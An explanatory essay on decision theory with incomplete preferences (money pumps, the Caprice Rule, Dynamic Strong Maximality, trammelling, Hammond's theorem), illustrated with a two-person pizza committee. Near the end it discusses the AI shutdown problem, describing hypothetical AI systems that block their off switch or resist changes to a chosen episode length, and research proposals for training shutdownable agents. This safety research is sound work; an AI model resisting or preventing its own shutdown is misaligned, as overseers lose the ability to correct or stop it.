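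A waiver could cause the same trouble. If the restaurant added an artichoke pizza, David might cite his one-in-three waiver as the standard for all disputed toppings, and John might answer that it reflected how often they used to start with anchovy. So they may prefer to leave some swaps out of the contract.

But this only partly defends the original committee. The buyer and seller leave their contract incomplete and still always make the efficient trade in the end, because a price can compensate whoever gives way. In the basic example, John and David can't pay each other, and once they know which pizza they have, one of them will refuse any waiver. Leaving the contract incomplete may be sensible if they can pay each other, but otherwise they will miss out on the pepperoni.

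### If there is no representative agent, why aren't economists rich?

*Why Not Subagents?* ends with a challenge to economists, most of whom deny that real markets have a representative agent. If a market has no utility function, its preferences have gaps, so some contract would benefit everyone in it, and whoever arranged that contract could charge for the service. One reader imagined an entrepreneur approaching San Francisco Bay Area residents who block each other's building projects and offering each a suitable set of waiver probabilities.

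The challenge has some merit. The two shoppers in the earlier example had $90 and $10 in spring and the reverse in autumn, and no utility function could explain their total purchases. Suppose that, a year earlier, they had known only that one would be rich and the other poor, with equal chances. If each man has the logarithmic utility from that example and takes prices as given, he values an even chance of $90 or $10 the same as a certain $30. By pooling their money, they could each have a certain $50. A broker could charge each man almost $20 to arrange this and still leave both better off. Each would then always have half the money, and the pair would buy slices and drinks as a single shopper would.

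But the members have to sign before they know who will be rich. Once David has the $90, he won't agree to share it, and no broker can earn a fee by asking him to. Much of the distribution of wealth in the real world was settled before people could sign anything about it, in some cases before they were born. So a market can lack a representative agent even when no mutually beneficial contracts are left to sign.

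Contracts that people could still sign have problems too. Someone with full insurance against losing her job may work less hard to keep it, and members who conceal how much they care about a trade may fail to reach a deal. If arranging a contract costs more than it would bring in, nobody can profit from closing the market's gap, so it remains. *Why Not Subagents?* expects most of the work to be designing and selling contracts whose benefits ordinary people can see. Insurers and derivatives exchanges already make money from such contracts, which suggests that markets move some distance toward a utility function but doesn't show that they reach one.

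### Signing with foresight, trading without it

In Wentworth and Lorell's argument, John and David think carefully about future offers when they sign the contract, but once trading starts they judge each offer as though it were the last. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this "inconsistently myopic" and suggests two remedies. One is to have something else, such as a designer or evolution, do the planning and the traders carry it out. The other is to let members look ahead while they trade and value each pizza by what it is likely to lead to. But then a mushroom pizza that vegetarians might want is worth more early in the evening than at closing time, so the contract would have to be a trading plan that covers each hour and each piece of news, rather than a ranking of pizzas.

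The philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply to the post centres on this mismatch. He argued that an agent that looks ahead can follow what he calls the Caprice Rule, which lets it take the sweetening without filling its gap. An agent that doesn't look ahead never notices that it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Either way, the agent has no reason of its own to become a utility maximiser. This argument is persuasive for a single agent, but it has less force for a committee whose members meet once to write the rules and then apply them without much thought, as many real committees do.

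Thornley also offered a counterexample. In pizza terms, suppose John and David must first choose mushroom or anchovy. On half of all evenings, taking the anchovy would later let them swap it for pepperoni, so mushroom is a mistake. On the other half, taking the mushroom would later let them swap it for anchovy plus a dollar, so anchovy is a mistake. If they choose mushroom with probability p, their chance of following a dominated plan is

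½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. Committing themselves to one pizza in advance doesn't reduce it.

The calculation is correct, but the pair would still sign a contract. Suppose that without one they toss a coin for the first pizza and then use their vetoes, and that a dollar is too little to change John's mind about anchovy. They get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, for averages of 2 and 1.5. If they instead agree that they will always take anchovy first and that David will waive his veto over pepperoni, they get pepperoni half the time and anchovy half the time, for averages of 2.5 and 2. Both men gain, even though they follow a dominated plan as often as before. Thornley himself warned that making dominated plans as rare as possible isn't always best. His example therefore shows that avoiding dominated plans doesn't by itself require complete preferences, but the members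 still have an incentive to sign.

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their post partly in response to Thornley's proposal that an AI system with a preference gap between being shut down sooner and later would have no reason to resist shutdown. If such gaps tend to close, the proposal fails. Thornley (2025) develops it further in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, and proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

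Even if nothing forces an agent to close the gap, it has no obvious reason to keep it open. An agent that prefers x to y will resist losing that preference, because it would then choose y, which it now likes less. But an agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to resist being given a preference for x, because it would then choose x, which it never considered worse than y. Thornley called this "a serious limitation" of his proposal in his original contest entry, and he told Wentworth in their exchange that he was still looking for a way around it.

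## Can planning ahead avoid the missed gains while preferences stay incomplete?

Wentworth and Lorell blame the missed pepperoni on gaps in the pair's preferences, which they want to close with contracts. Thornley instead blames the veto rule, which he calls myopic because it compares each new pizza only with the current one. He argues that an agent with the same gaps can get the pepperoni if it compares whole sequences of swaps. Foresight alone isn't enough, since John foresees David's veto and refuses the anchovy.

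Thornley's argument concerns a single agent, so suppose one diner, Nina, has the preferences that John and David have as a pair. She prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of those toppings.

### Never settling for less than you turned down

Thornley first proposed a policy of never choosing an option if you previously turned down one you strictly prefer to it. In the souring tree, Nina starts with pepperoni and may swap it for anchovy. If she swaps, she has turned down pepperoni, which she strictly prefers to mushroom, so she refuses the mushroom that comes next. She therefore ends with either pepperoni or anchovy.

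Thornley proves that this policy never makes her act against her own preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can work backwards from the last one. Suppose she can take A now or choose between B and C later.

1. If she preferred A to both B and C, she would foresee this and take A. So if she goes on, at least one of B and C is not worse than A.
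2. Suppose she prefers A to B. The policy then rules out B and requires C.
3. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers B to C.
4. But then she prefers A to B and B to C, so she also prefers A to C. Both B and C are worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

The same approach works in longer decision trees. Nina can pick any ending, as long as no other ending in the tree is better by her preferences, and follow the path to it. Nothing she gives up along the way is better than that ending, so she never has to choose against a preference or end up with something worse than an option she turned down.

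For about fifteen years, AI safety researchers had claimed that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following dominated plans. Thornley used the policy to argue against this claim, and concluded that none of the theorems they cited proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey describe which preferences have an expected-utility function, without mentioning dominated plans. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

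Money-pump arguments have to assume that the agent won't adopt a policy like Thornley's. Gustafsson assumes this because he thinks options that are no longer available shouldn't affect a rational choice. But Thornley is asking what a capable agent would do. Such an agent has a practical reason to remember what it turned down if doing so saves it money and never conflicts with its preferences.

### The Caprice Rule

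The policy doesn't help in the sweetening tree. Nina starts with mushroom and hasn't turned anything down, so she may refuse the anchovy and never reach the pepperoni. In his reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley therefore gave a broader rule. He called it the Caprice Rule, after a rule of Brian Weatherson's for agents with several probability functions:

- Don't make a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that ranks at least as high on all your utility functions and higher on at least one.
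- Choose among the remaining sequences however you like.

Nina has two utility functions, David's and John's. Pepperoni scores higher than mushroom on both (2 to 1 on David's and 3 to 2 on John's), so she is not allowed to end up with mushroom when she could have pepperoni.

| Rule | Souring tree, starting with pepperoni | Sweetening tree, starting with mushroom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto on each swap | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
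| Never settle for less than you turned down | Pepperoni or anchovy | Mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni |
| Caprice Rule | Pepperoni or anchovy | Anchovy or pepperoni |

In the sweetening tree, the Caprice Rule requires Nina to accept the anchovy but allows her either to keep it or to swap it for pepperoni. She avoids the missed gain without filling the gap in her preferences.

The Caprice Rule also avoids the loss in the longer tree, where Gustafsson's lawyer pays a dollar to keep her own job. She prefers either career without a fee to the same career with one, so under the rule she ends up as a lawyer or a clarinettist and pays nothing. Someone who can count on following the rule doesn't need Gustafsson's precaution of paying early.

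### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Picking a good plan is of little use to an agent that later abandons it. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of planning:

- A *naive* chooser picks an acceptable plan at each offer, takes its next step, and picks again at the next offer.
- A *sophisticated* chooser uses backward induction to predict what she will do later, and considers only plans that she would carry out.
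- A *resolute* chooser picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if she would later prefer something else.

Suppose Nina plans to swap her pepperoni for anchovy and stop there. Someone then offers to swap the anchovy for mushroom. A naive Nina, who looks only at what is still available, has no preference between the two and may accept. A sophisticated Nina would have foreseen the offer, but she can't predict her answer from her preferences. A resolute Nina refuses the mushroom because she planned to stop at anchovy.

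Resolute choice is easier to defend for Nina than for the job candidate with circular preferences. To keep contract A without paying the dean, the candidate would have to turn down contract C at the last offer, even though he prefers C to A. To follow her plan, Nina only has to choose between two pizzas when she prefers neither to the other.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule that works for all three kinds of planner. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, an agent rejects every option that is worse than another available option, then rejects any option it considers exactly as good as a rejected one, and repeats. Suppose Nina is indifferent between mushroom pizza on a thin crust and on a thick one. She prefers pepperoni to the thin mushroom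 pizza but can't compare it with the thick one. The thick mushroom pizza is maximal because no available option is better, but Strong Maximality rules it out because Nina considers it exactly as good as the thin one, which is worse than pepperoni.

This example breaks transitivity, which Bradley thinks rationality doesn't require of incomplete preferences. He requires only strong acyclicity, which the coffee drinker with her lumps of sugar violates. He shows that Strong Maximality always leaves an agent something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences meet this condition.

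Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), permits a plan if it passes Strong Maximality among the plans still available and no plan was preferred to it at an earlier offer. The second condition makes Nina refuse the mushroom after she has given up pepperoni. It only narrows the choice among plans that pass the first, so it never makes her choose against a preference.

Petersen wants an agent that can't be exploited and never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The propositions assume strong acyclicity and preferences that don't change between offers.

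| Way of choosing | When the agent knows the offers | When the offers are uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive, with DSM | It ends only with strongly maximal options | Its plans stay acceptable if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated, with Strong Maximality | It can miss a sure gain | No guarantee |
| Sophisticated, with DSM | It ends with a strongly maximal option | Its plans stay acceptable without that restriction |
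| Resolute | It never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start | The same |

The restriction on the naive chooser matters when someone predicts her behaviour. For example, a waiter might bring anchovy only to diners he expects to keep it, so Nina's chance of getting anchovy would depend on whether she plans to keep it.

Petersen's Proposition 4 shows that sophisticated choice with Strong Maximality fails because it compares options too locally. Suppose a diner prefers sausage to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between sausage and mushroom. She can take mushroom now, or wait and choose between pepperoni and sausage. Working backwards, she sees that she would choose sausage, so she drops pepperoni. She then compares sausage with mushroom, has no preference, and may take the mushroom, although she prefers pepperoni and could have had it. DSM rules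 this out because waiting for pepperoni was a better plan at the start. John and David can't make this mistake, since preferences that come from unanimity are transitive.

### When the pepperoni may not come

Wentworth objected that the Caprice Rule requires an agent to know in advance which trades it will be offered. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain series of offers as a lottery and compare lotteries.

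Suppose the pair have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, but will then be offered pepperoni only with probability r. They plan to take the anchovy, then swap it for pepperoni if they can. David's average utility from this plan is 3(1 − r) + 2r, or 3 − r. John's is 1(1 − r) + 3r, or 1 + 2r. Keeping mushroom gives David 1 and John 2.

| Chance of pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
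| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

The plan always suits David, but it suits John only if pepperoni's chance is at least 1/2. At that point or above it, the Caprice Rule forbids Nina to keep the mushroom, because the plan is at least as good on both utility functions and better on David's. Below it, she may refuse the anchovy and find out later that the pepperoni would have come. She has then missed a gain, but not a sure one. (One might say that she should take the anchovy anyway, since she would end with pepperoni or with something no worse than mushroom. That needs a further principle about gambles, which Thornley rejects.)

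So planning ahead doesn't guarantee that Nina gets the pepperoni whenever it was possible. An agent with a utility function has no such guarantee either. If John alone were choosing, he too would keep the mushroom whenever the chance of getting pepperoni was below 1/2.

### The holiday puzzle

Inertia protects someone who already has something to keep. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley examines a puzzle of Brian Hedden's in which the chooser starts with nothing. A traveller can't compare a safari with a scuba-diving trip, and adding $50 to either wouldn't make her prefer it. One box holds a ticket for the safari and another holds a ticket for the scuba trip. On Monday she puts $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday she chooses a box to take.

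Suppose she puts the money with the safari. On Tuesday she must choose between the safari with $50 and scuba diving without it, and she prefers neither. But if she takes the scuba tickets, she has thrown away $50, because she could have put the money in that box. The puzzle is that three plausible claims conflict:

- Preferences can have gaps.
- It is permissible to choose any maximal option.
- It is irrational to take the box without the money.

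Hedden accepts that she may take the box without the money. Martin Peterson and Adam Elga deny that preferences can have gaps. Bradley gives up the claim that every maximal option is permissible.

The obvious way to do that is to say she should make a plan on Monday and follow it. Elga objects that it is odd for Tuesday's requirements to depend on Monday when her options and preferences are the same as if Monday had never happened. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson ask what it could mean to choose against one's preferences for the sake of a plan. Peterson points out that she might not know on Monday that Tuesday's choice is coming, and then she would have no plan to follow.

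Bradley answers with a theory in two layers: people choose by preference where they can, and use a procedure for *picking* where their preferences don't decide. We often pick without a reason to prefer what we pick, as when a shopper takes the soup can that leaves the display symmetrical. Bradley thinks that some ways of picking among incomparable options are more rational than others. On his account, by putting the money with the safari, the traveller commits herself to pick consistently with that choice later. The commitment covers even choices that nobody foresaw, just as someone who asserts a claim is committed to its logical consequences before she has worked them out.

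Bradley argues that she should honour the commitment on Tuesday because she has to pick something, nothing in her preferences counts against the safari, and a general policy of picking consistently saves her money. He compares this policy to exercising regularly, which is worthwhile even though no particular Tuesday's exercise matters much. This seems reason enough to break a tie. It doesn't refute Elga, who could still say that her preferences on Tuesday permit either box, but it shows that she can avoid losing the $50 without sacrificing anything.

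Bradley argues that a person with stable preferences can always make this kind of commitment in cases like the holiday puzzle, but leaves a general proof to future work. Petersen's propositions about DSM are results of that kind.

### David can't merely break a tie

Seamus Bradley explains the puzzle by imagining the traveller's possible complete rankings as a group of "avatars". On Monday, every avatar agrees that she shouldn't put the money with the safari and then take the scuba trip. By Tuesday they disagree, because the avatars that prefer scuba diving wanted the money in the other box, and now that the money is with the safari, their best remaining option is the scuba trip without it.

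David is in the same position once the pair have swapped mushroom for anchovy. He agreed to the plan because going from mushroom to pepperoni would raise his utility from 1 to 2. But he now has anchovy, so following the plan would lower his utility from 3 to 2. The traveller loses nothing when she overrules some of her avatars, because they are only a way of describing one person. David, however, is a separate person with a complete ranking, and he would have to choose against it to follow the plan.

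Thornley's proof therefore holds for the pair's shared preferences but not for each member's own. To get the pepperoni, they still need something that binds David, such as a contract or a chair with authority to carry out the plan. If the pepperoni is only 80 per cent likely to come, John also needs to know that David will give way at least 5/8 of the time when it does.

This agreement is much narrower than one that gives the pair a utility function. It covers a particular series of offers and leaves the gap in their preferences in place. If someone offers them anchovy in exchange for pepperoni the next evening, with no further offers to follow, John can still veto the trade.

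The pair would also be unwise to adopt the Caprice Rule exactly as Thornley states it. The rule lets them swap pepperoni for anchovy in the souring tree, which would lower John's utility from 3 to 1. In the sweetening tree, it doesn't specify who decides whether to keep the anchovy. If they toss a fair coin, John's expected utility is 2, the same as from mushroom, and any bias toward anchovy makes him worse off than under the old rule.

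A committee can avoid missed gains by applying its vetoes to whole plans. It adopts a plan only if no member expects to be worse off than if they kept the current pizza, and at least one expects to be better off. Under this rule, John and David trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. In the souring tree, they keep the pepperoni. Each member still has a veto but must use it before the first trade.

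### Do the gaps survive?

Even a single agent that plans well might gradually lose the gaps in its preferences. After giving up pepperoni for anchovy, Nina must refuse mushroom, as if she preferred anchovy to it. After many such choices, her past choices might settle nearly every new one, and she would behave as if her preferences were complete. Petersen calls this *trammelling*.

Petersen, writing with Eric Chen, first separates what an agent must choose from what it happens to choose. Say a hungry and thirsty mule is five metres from both hay and water, which lie in different directions. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it had to choose the hay or would choose it again. Similarly, DSM lets Nina pick any strongly maximal plan, and her later choices only carry out that plan.

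This answer doesn't cover offers that Nina never thought possible, because she couldn't have planned for them. Petersen shows that unexpected offers cause no trammelling if they only bring back options she already knew about, but new options can cause some. Suppose Nina picks anchovy over pepperoni, expecting no more offers, and someone then offers her mushroom. She has to keep the anchovy, because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni she turned down.

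This can only go so far. Suppose all the options fall into classes, so that Nina can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes. The best option in each class is never worse than anything she has turned down, so her past choices never stop her from choosing it. She can therefore always choose at least one option from each class.

With only mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, there are two classes, and the gap between pepperoni and anchovy remains. But the full menu can't be sorted this way, because Nina can compare sausage with both pepperoni and anchovy but can't compare those two with each other. Many ordinary gaps are like this. An extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between law and the clarinet, but an extra million dollars probably would, and then the careers no longer fall into separate classes. So Petersen's bound protects only gaps that no improvement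 could close, which may be a small share of the gaps people have.

Wentworth's deeper objection is that DSM moves all the trammelling to the beginning. The agent somehow picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. It could have picked a different plan, but that matters little if we care about how the agent behaves.

An example with two dinners supports him. On Monday, Nina can have pepperoni or anchovy. On Tuesday, she can have pepperoni, or anchovy and a dollar. Suppose she knows this in advance and adds up her utilities over the two evenings. She must not choose anchovy on Monday and pepperoni on Tuesday, because the reverse order would give her the same two pizzas and a dollar. She may choose any of the other three combinations. Each of those fits some complete ranking, so only the combination she must avoid would have revealed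 the gap in her preferences.

Petersen replied that one run of choices doesn't show what the agent would do if it started again. If Nina plans each week separately, she might choose anchovy on both evenings this week and pepperoni on both evenings next week. She also wouldn't pay at the start to make one permissible plan more likely than another. Both seem to be right. Someone who watches Nina carry out one plan may never see a gap, but the gap still affects which plans she might adopt and what she would pay to change them.

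Thornley cares about these gaps because of the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as the problem of designing AI systems that people can safely turn off, that neither prevent nor cause their own shutdown, and that otherwise pursue their goals effectively. A system that prefers to run longer has a reason to block the off switch, and one that prefers to stop sooner has a reason to press it. Indifference is too fragile, since a small improvement to either outcome would create a preference. His 2025 proposal therefore allows preferences only between courses of events of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues train agents for this in simple grid games, using a reward that encourages them to vary the game's length at random. The agents are also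 scored on how many coins they collect for each length. If no number of coins makes games of different lengths comparable, these are the kind of gaps that Petersen's bound protects. But an agent might pick a length at random and then resist anyone who tried to change it, and Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans at the start doesn't rule this out. Thornley relies on a further condition, that the agent prefers one option to another if the first does at least as well for every possible time of shutdown and better for some. Resisting shutdown usually uses up resources, so the agent would prefer not to resist. He argues that trammelling wouldn't undo this, because it can turn gaps into preferences but can't reverse preferences the agent already has.

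## Does consistency across decision trees require complete preferences?

Nina, the diner with John and David's joint preferences, can keep her preference gaps and still avoid dominated plans, but only if what she has turned down affects her later choices. An argument that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988 rules out this effect. Hammond requires only that an agent's behaviour be consistent across different decision trees, and he proves that this is possible only if the behaviour comes from a complete and transitive ranking. His argument involves no exploiter, no fees and no assumption that anyone values money.

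### Hammond's assumptions

- *Every tree:* the agent has at least one acceptable move at every decision, in every finite tree we can build from the possible outcomes.
- *Outcomes only:* if two trees put the same outcomes within reach, the agent may end with the same ones in both.
- *Fresh start:* at any later decision, the agent may do exactly what it could do if the tree began there.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, motivates the argument with a story from Leonard Savage. A man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio. He faces the same outcomes either way, so he concludes that he was about to make a mistake.

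Hammond calls *outcomes only* "consequentialism". *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (Levi 2012) quotes Hammond's opening remark that decision theorists almost never question whether we should value acts by their consequences. But the assumptions require more than valuing acts by their consequences. Someone could care only about which pizza she eats and still think that having passed up a better one is a reason not to take a worse one now.

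*Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2009) illustrates the *fresh start* assumption with a choice of desserts. A guest can take scones, or turn them down and choose between cake and ice cream. She violates fresh start if she would accept only ice cream after turning down the scones, but would accept either cake or ice cream if nobody had mentioned scones.

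### From trees to a ranking

Let C(F) be the set of outcomes the agent may end with when F is the set of reachable outcomes. Under *Outcomes only*, C(F) doesn't depend on the shape of the tree. Suppose G is a smaller menu inside F that contains at least one member of C(F). In one possible tree, the agent first either takes something outside G or goes on to choose from G.

1. All of F is within reach, so the agent may end with exactly the outcomes in C(F).
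2. Some of these are in G, so the agent may go on.
3. By *fresh start*, it may then take exactly the outcomes in C(G).
4. Therefore C(G) = C(F) ∩ G.

In other words, removing options from a menu doesn't change which of the others are acceptable, provided that at least one acceptable option remains.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that choices with this property come from a complete and transitive ranking. In this ranking, x is at least as high as y if the agent may choose x when only x and y are available. Suppose x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. The agent must find something acceptable among the three. If z is acceptable there, so is y, because the agent may choose y from the pair y and z. If y is acceptable, so is x, because the agent may choose x from the pair x and y. So x is acceptable among the three, and it stays acceptable when we remove y. Therefore x ranks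 at least as high as z.

A coin toss shows how *fresh start* and *outcomes only* lead to the independence axiom. Suppose Nina chooses between pepperoni and mushroom pizza if the coin lands heads, and gets plain cheese if it lands tails. By *fresh start*, she may choose after heads as she would if the two pizzas were her only decision. Her possible results are the same as if she chose before the toss between two gambles, "pepperoni on heads, cheese on tails" and "mushroom on heads, cheese on tails". By *outcomes only*, she must therefore rank the gambles as she ranks the pizzas.

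The same reasoning works for any chance of heads above zero. At zero, both gambles would be cheese for certain, so she would be indifferent between them and would have to be indifferent between the pizzas too. Zero probabilities would make an agent indifferent between everything in this way, so Hammond excludes them. If behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, the ranking has an expected-utility function.

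In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond thinks these results require critics of expected-utility theory to explain how their agents would choose in decision trees as well as in single decisions. He thinks the results don't really justify the theory itself.

### The three-pizza tree

Nina prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. Suppose she may choose any maximal option. From all three pizzas, she may then choose pepperoni or anchovy. If only mushroom and anchovy are available, she may choose either. Now let her choose in two steps:

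```
First choice ---> pepperoni
     |
   go on
     |
Second choice ---> mushroom or anchovy
```

By *outcomes only*, she may end with pepperoni or anchovy, just as in the single choice. So she may go on, since she can't get anchovy otherwise. But by *fresh start*, she may then take the mushroom. The tree therefore allows an outcome that the single choice forbids. (It has the same shape as the souring tree, in which she starts with pepperoni.)

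If Nina accepts Hammond's assumptions and still prefers pepperoni to mushroom, she must close her gaps in one of these ways:

| Acceptable from all three | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| Pepperoni only | She prefers pepperoni to anchovy |
| Pepperoni and anchovy | She is indifferent between them and prefers both to mushroom |
| Anchovy only | She prefers anchovy to pepperoni |

Nina's problem also arises with money, as an example in Huntley and Troffaes (2011), *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, shows. An agent can keep what she has, or go on and choose between a sure loss of 1 and a bet that either loses 2 or wins 2. Suppose she rejects an option only if another does better however the bet turns out. Then keeping her money is better than the sure loss, but she can't compare the bet with either. Huntley and Troffaes prove that an agent who selects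 whole plans by comparing their results can satisfy *fresh start* only with a complete and transitive ranking, even if the theory contains no probabilities or utilities.

### How much of completeness is an assumption?

Hammond defines preference by choices between two options. If only x is acceptable when the agent chooses between x and y, it prefers x, and if both are acceptable, it is indifferent. Every tree requires at least one acceptable choice, so the agent must have a preference or be indifferent between any two options. In this sense, his definition of preference already includes completeness. He cites Arrow's remark that "abstention from a decision cannot exist", and adds that we can make this true by definition by listing abstention as an option.

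Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, similarly call completeness "almost a truism" when preferences are what a consumer's choices reveal. Completeness still requires the consumer to make the same choices under the same conditions.

The substantial result is transitivity. Under Hammond's definition, Nina is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy and between anchovy and pepperoni, yet she prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Someone with a preference gap fails the small-improvement test in this way. Hammond's proof rules out this pattern, so if Nina may choose either of two options, she must treat them as exactly equal in every other choice. He concludes that the proof rules out the incomparability Ruth Chang describes. It does rule out such incomparability in choices, but Nina could choose as if anchovy and pepperoni were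 equally good while believing that they aren't and that neither is better.

Gilboa and his colleagues allow for such an agent by using two preference relations. The first ranks x above y when the agent can convince others that choosing x is right, and it may be incomplete. The second is complete and covers choices that others can't convince her are wrong. They compare the first to criminal law, where a court needs proof of guilt and otherwise falls back on "not guilty", and the second to civil law, where a court has no such default and must still decide. However, their agent completes her preferences by valuing each option at its worst forecast. This violates independence, so she doesn't satisfy Hammond's assumptions either.

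### Which assumption the committee violates

John and David each have a complete ranking, and each can satisfy all of Hammond's assumptions when he chooses alone, but together they violate *outcomes only*. Suppose they can only get pepperoni or anchovy pizza. If they start with pepperoni, John vetoes switching to anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, David vetoes switching to pepperoni. They end up with different pizzas in the two cases, even though the same two outcomes are available in both.

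When a group's members disagree, any rule that protects every member from ending up worse off than at the start violates Hammond's assumptions, because the protection depends on where the members start as well as on what they can reach. To satisfy those assumptions, the group must give up this protection, for instance by maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The pair could try to keep *outcomes only* by counting the starting point as part of the outcome, so that "anchovy after starting with pepperoni" differs from "anchovy after starting with anchovy". But *every tree* would then require them to behave acceptably in trees that can't exist, such as one that starts with anchovy and ends in "anchovy after starting with pepperoni". They would therefore have to give up *every tree* instead.

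### Letting the past count

Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice keeps *dynamic consistency* but gives up *separability*, two requirements that *fresh start* combines. Huntley and Troffaes define both in terms of the plans an agent finds acceptable at a later decision. Dynamic consistency requires these to be exactly what remains of the plans the agent accepted at the start, and separability requires them to be the plans it would accept if the tree began at that decision.

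So once Nina has passed up pepperoni, she may take only anchovy, even though she could have taken mushroom if pepperoni had never been available. Dynamic Strong Maximality, the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, violates separability in the same way.

Mark Machina had defended something similar for risk in 1989. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She answers that he has had his chance. If she had to ignore the first toss, she couldn't give that answer and would go on tossing forever.

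Hammond could reply that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat". This reply has the same problem as counting John and David's first pizza as part of the outcome, because some trees would have to offer "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" even though they contain no toss.

It is easier to accept that the past should count in Machina's example than in Nina's. Machina's mother cares about fairness, and the coin toss made the result fair. The pepperoni Nina passed up doesn't make a mushroom pizza taste any worse. Her only reason for refusing the mushroom is the practical one of avoiding a dominated plan. Someone who agrees with Gustafsson that lost options shouldn't count will reject that reason.

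### How harmful is the mismatch?

In the three-pizza tree, Nina can plan to go on and take anchovy, and she would still find anchovy acceptable at the second choice. The conflict arises only because she would find mushroom acceptable there too.

Huntley and Troffaes show that this weaker kind of consistency holds generally for agents who choose maximal options, and that they can still solve trees by backward induction. Nina, for example, starts with the second choice and keeps both mushroom and anchovy. She then compares both with pepperoni and drops mushroom, which leaves pepperoni and anchovy, as in the single choice.

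So the mismatch does no harm as long as she remembers her plan and sticks to it. Huntley and Troffaes still regard *fresh start* as desirable and would think carefully before abandoning it. They note that an agent has only her own resolve to hold her to a plan, unless she has told others in advance to carry it out. A committee can easily do that, for example by giving the waiter written instructions.

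### Giving up the ranking or giving up independence

Critics of Hammond's theorem can give up either independence or the complete ranking. In experiments by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg, many people make choices that violate independence. Seidenfeld (1988) says in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* that theorists have often responded by relaxing independence. He argues that in sequential choice it is safer to keep independence and give up the complete ranking, as Isaac Levi had proposed.

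In an example similar to Seidenfeld's, one ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $10 if it stays dry. Two bettors each have two forecasts for rain, 40 and 60 per cent. One is cautious and values each option by the forecast that is worst for it, so her preferences are complete but violate independence. The other has Bewley's preferences, which respect independence but are incomplete.

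| | Cautious bettor | Bewley's bettor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain ticket | $4 | $4 to $6 |
| Dry ticket | $4 | $4 to $6 |
| A coin toss decides which ticket | $5 | $5 |

The coin toss is worth $5 on either forecast because it gives an even chance of winning $10 whatever the weather. Suppose each bettor gets a ticket by coin toss and can then exchange it for $4.50. Before the toss, both would rather plan to keep whichever ticket they get than plan to exchange either one. After the toss, the cautious bettor values her ticket at only $4 and wants to exchange it. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 50 cents in advance to anyone who can stop the exchange from being offered. Bewley's bettor has no preference between her ticket and $4.50, so her preferences give her no reason to abandon the plan.

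Seidenfeld argues that replacing an option at a later decision with another that the agent will then consider exactly as good shouldn't change what she does at the start. He objects that the cautious bettor violates this principle. Suppose the later offer for the ticket is $3, which both bettors would refuse. At the start, the cautious bettor prefers the coin toss, worth $5, to $4.50 in cash. Now replace each ticket with $4, which she will consider exactly as good once the coin has landed. The toss is then worth $4, so she takes the $4.50 instead. This can't happen to Bewley's bettor. She considers two options exactly as good only if they are worth the same on both forecasts, so substituting one for the other doesn't change the value of the whole tree.

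Critics of independence can answer that the substitution test assumes what Seidenfeld wants to prove. They deny that options of equal value after a toss must contribute equally before it. Seidenfeld later offered a separate proof of the requirement, but Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that the proof was invalid.

McClennen, who preferred to give up independence, has another answer. A resolute cautious bettor would keep her ticket as planned. But she would have to refuse $4.50 for something she values at $4, whereas Bewley's bettor never has to choose against a preference. So Seidenfeld seems right that gaps in preferences are easier to manage than violations of independence, even if his substitution test is open to dispute.

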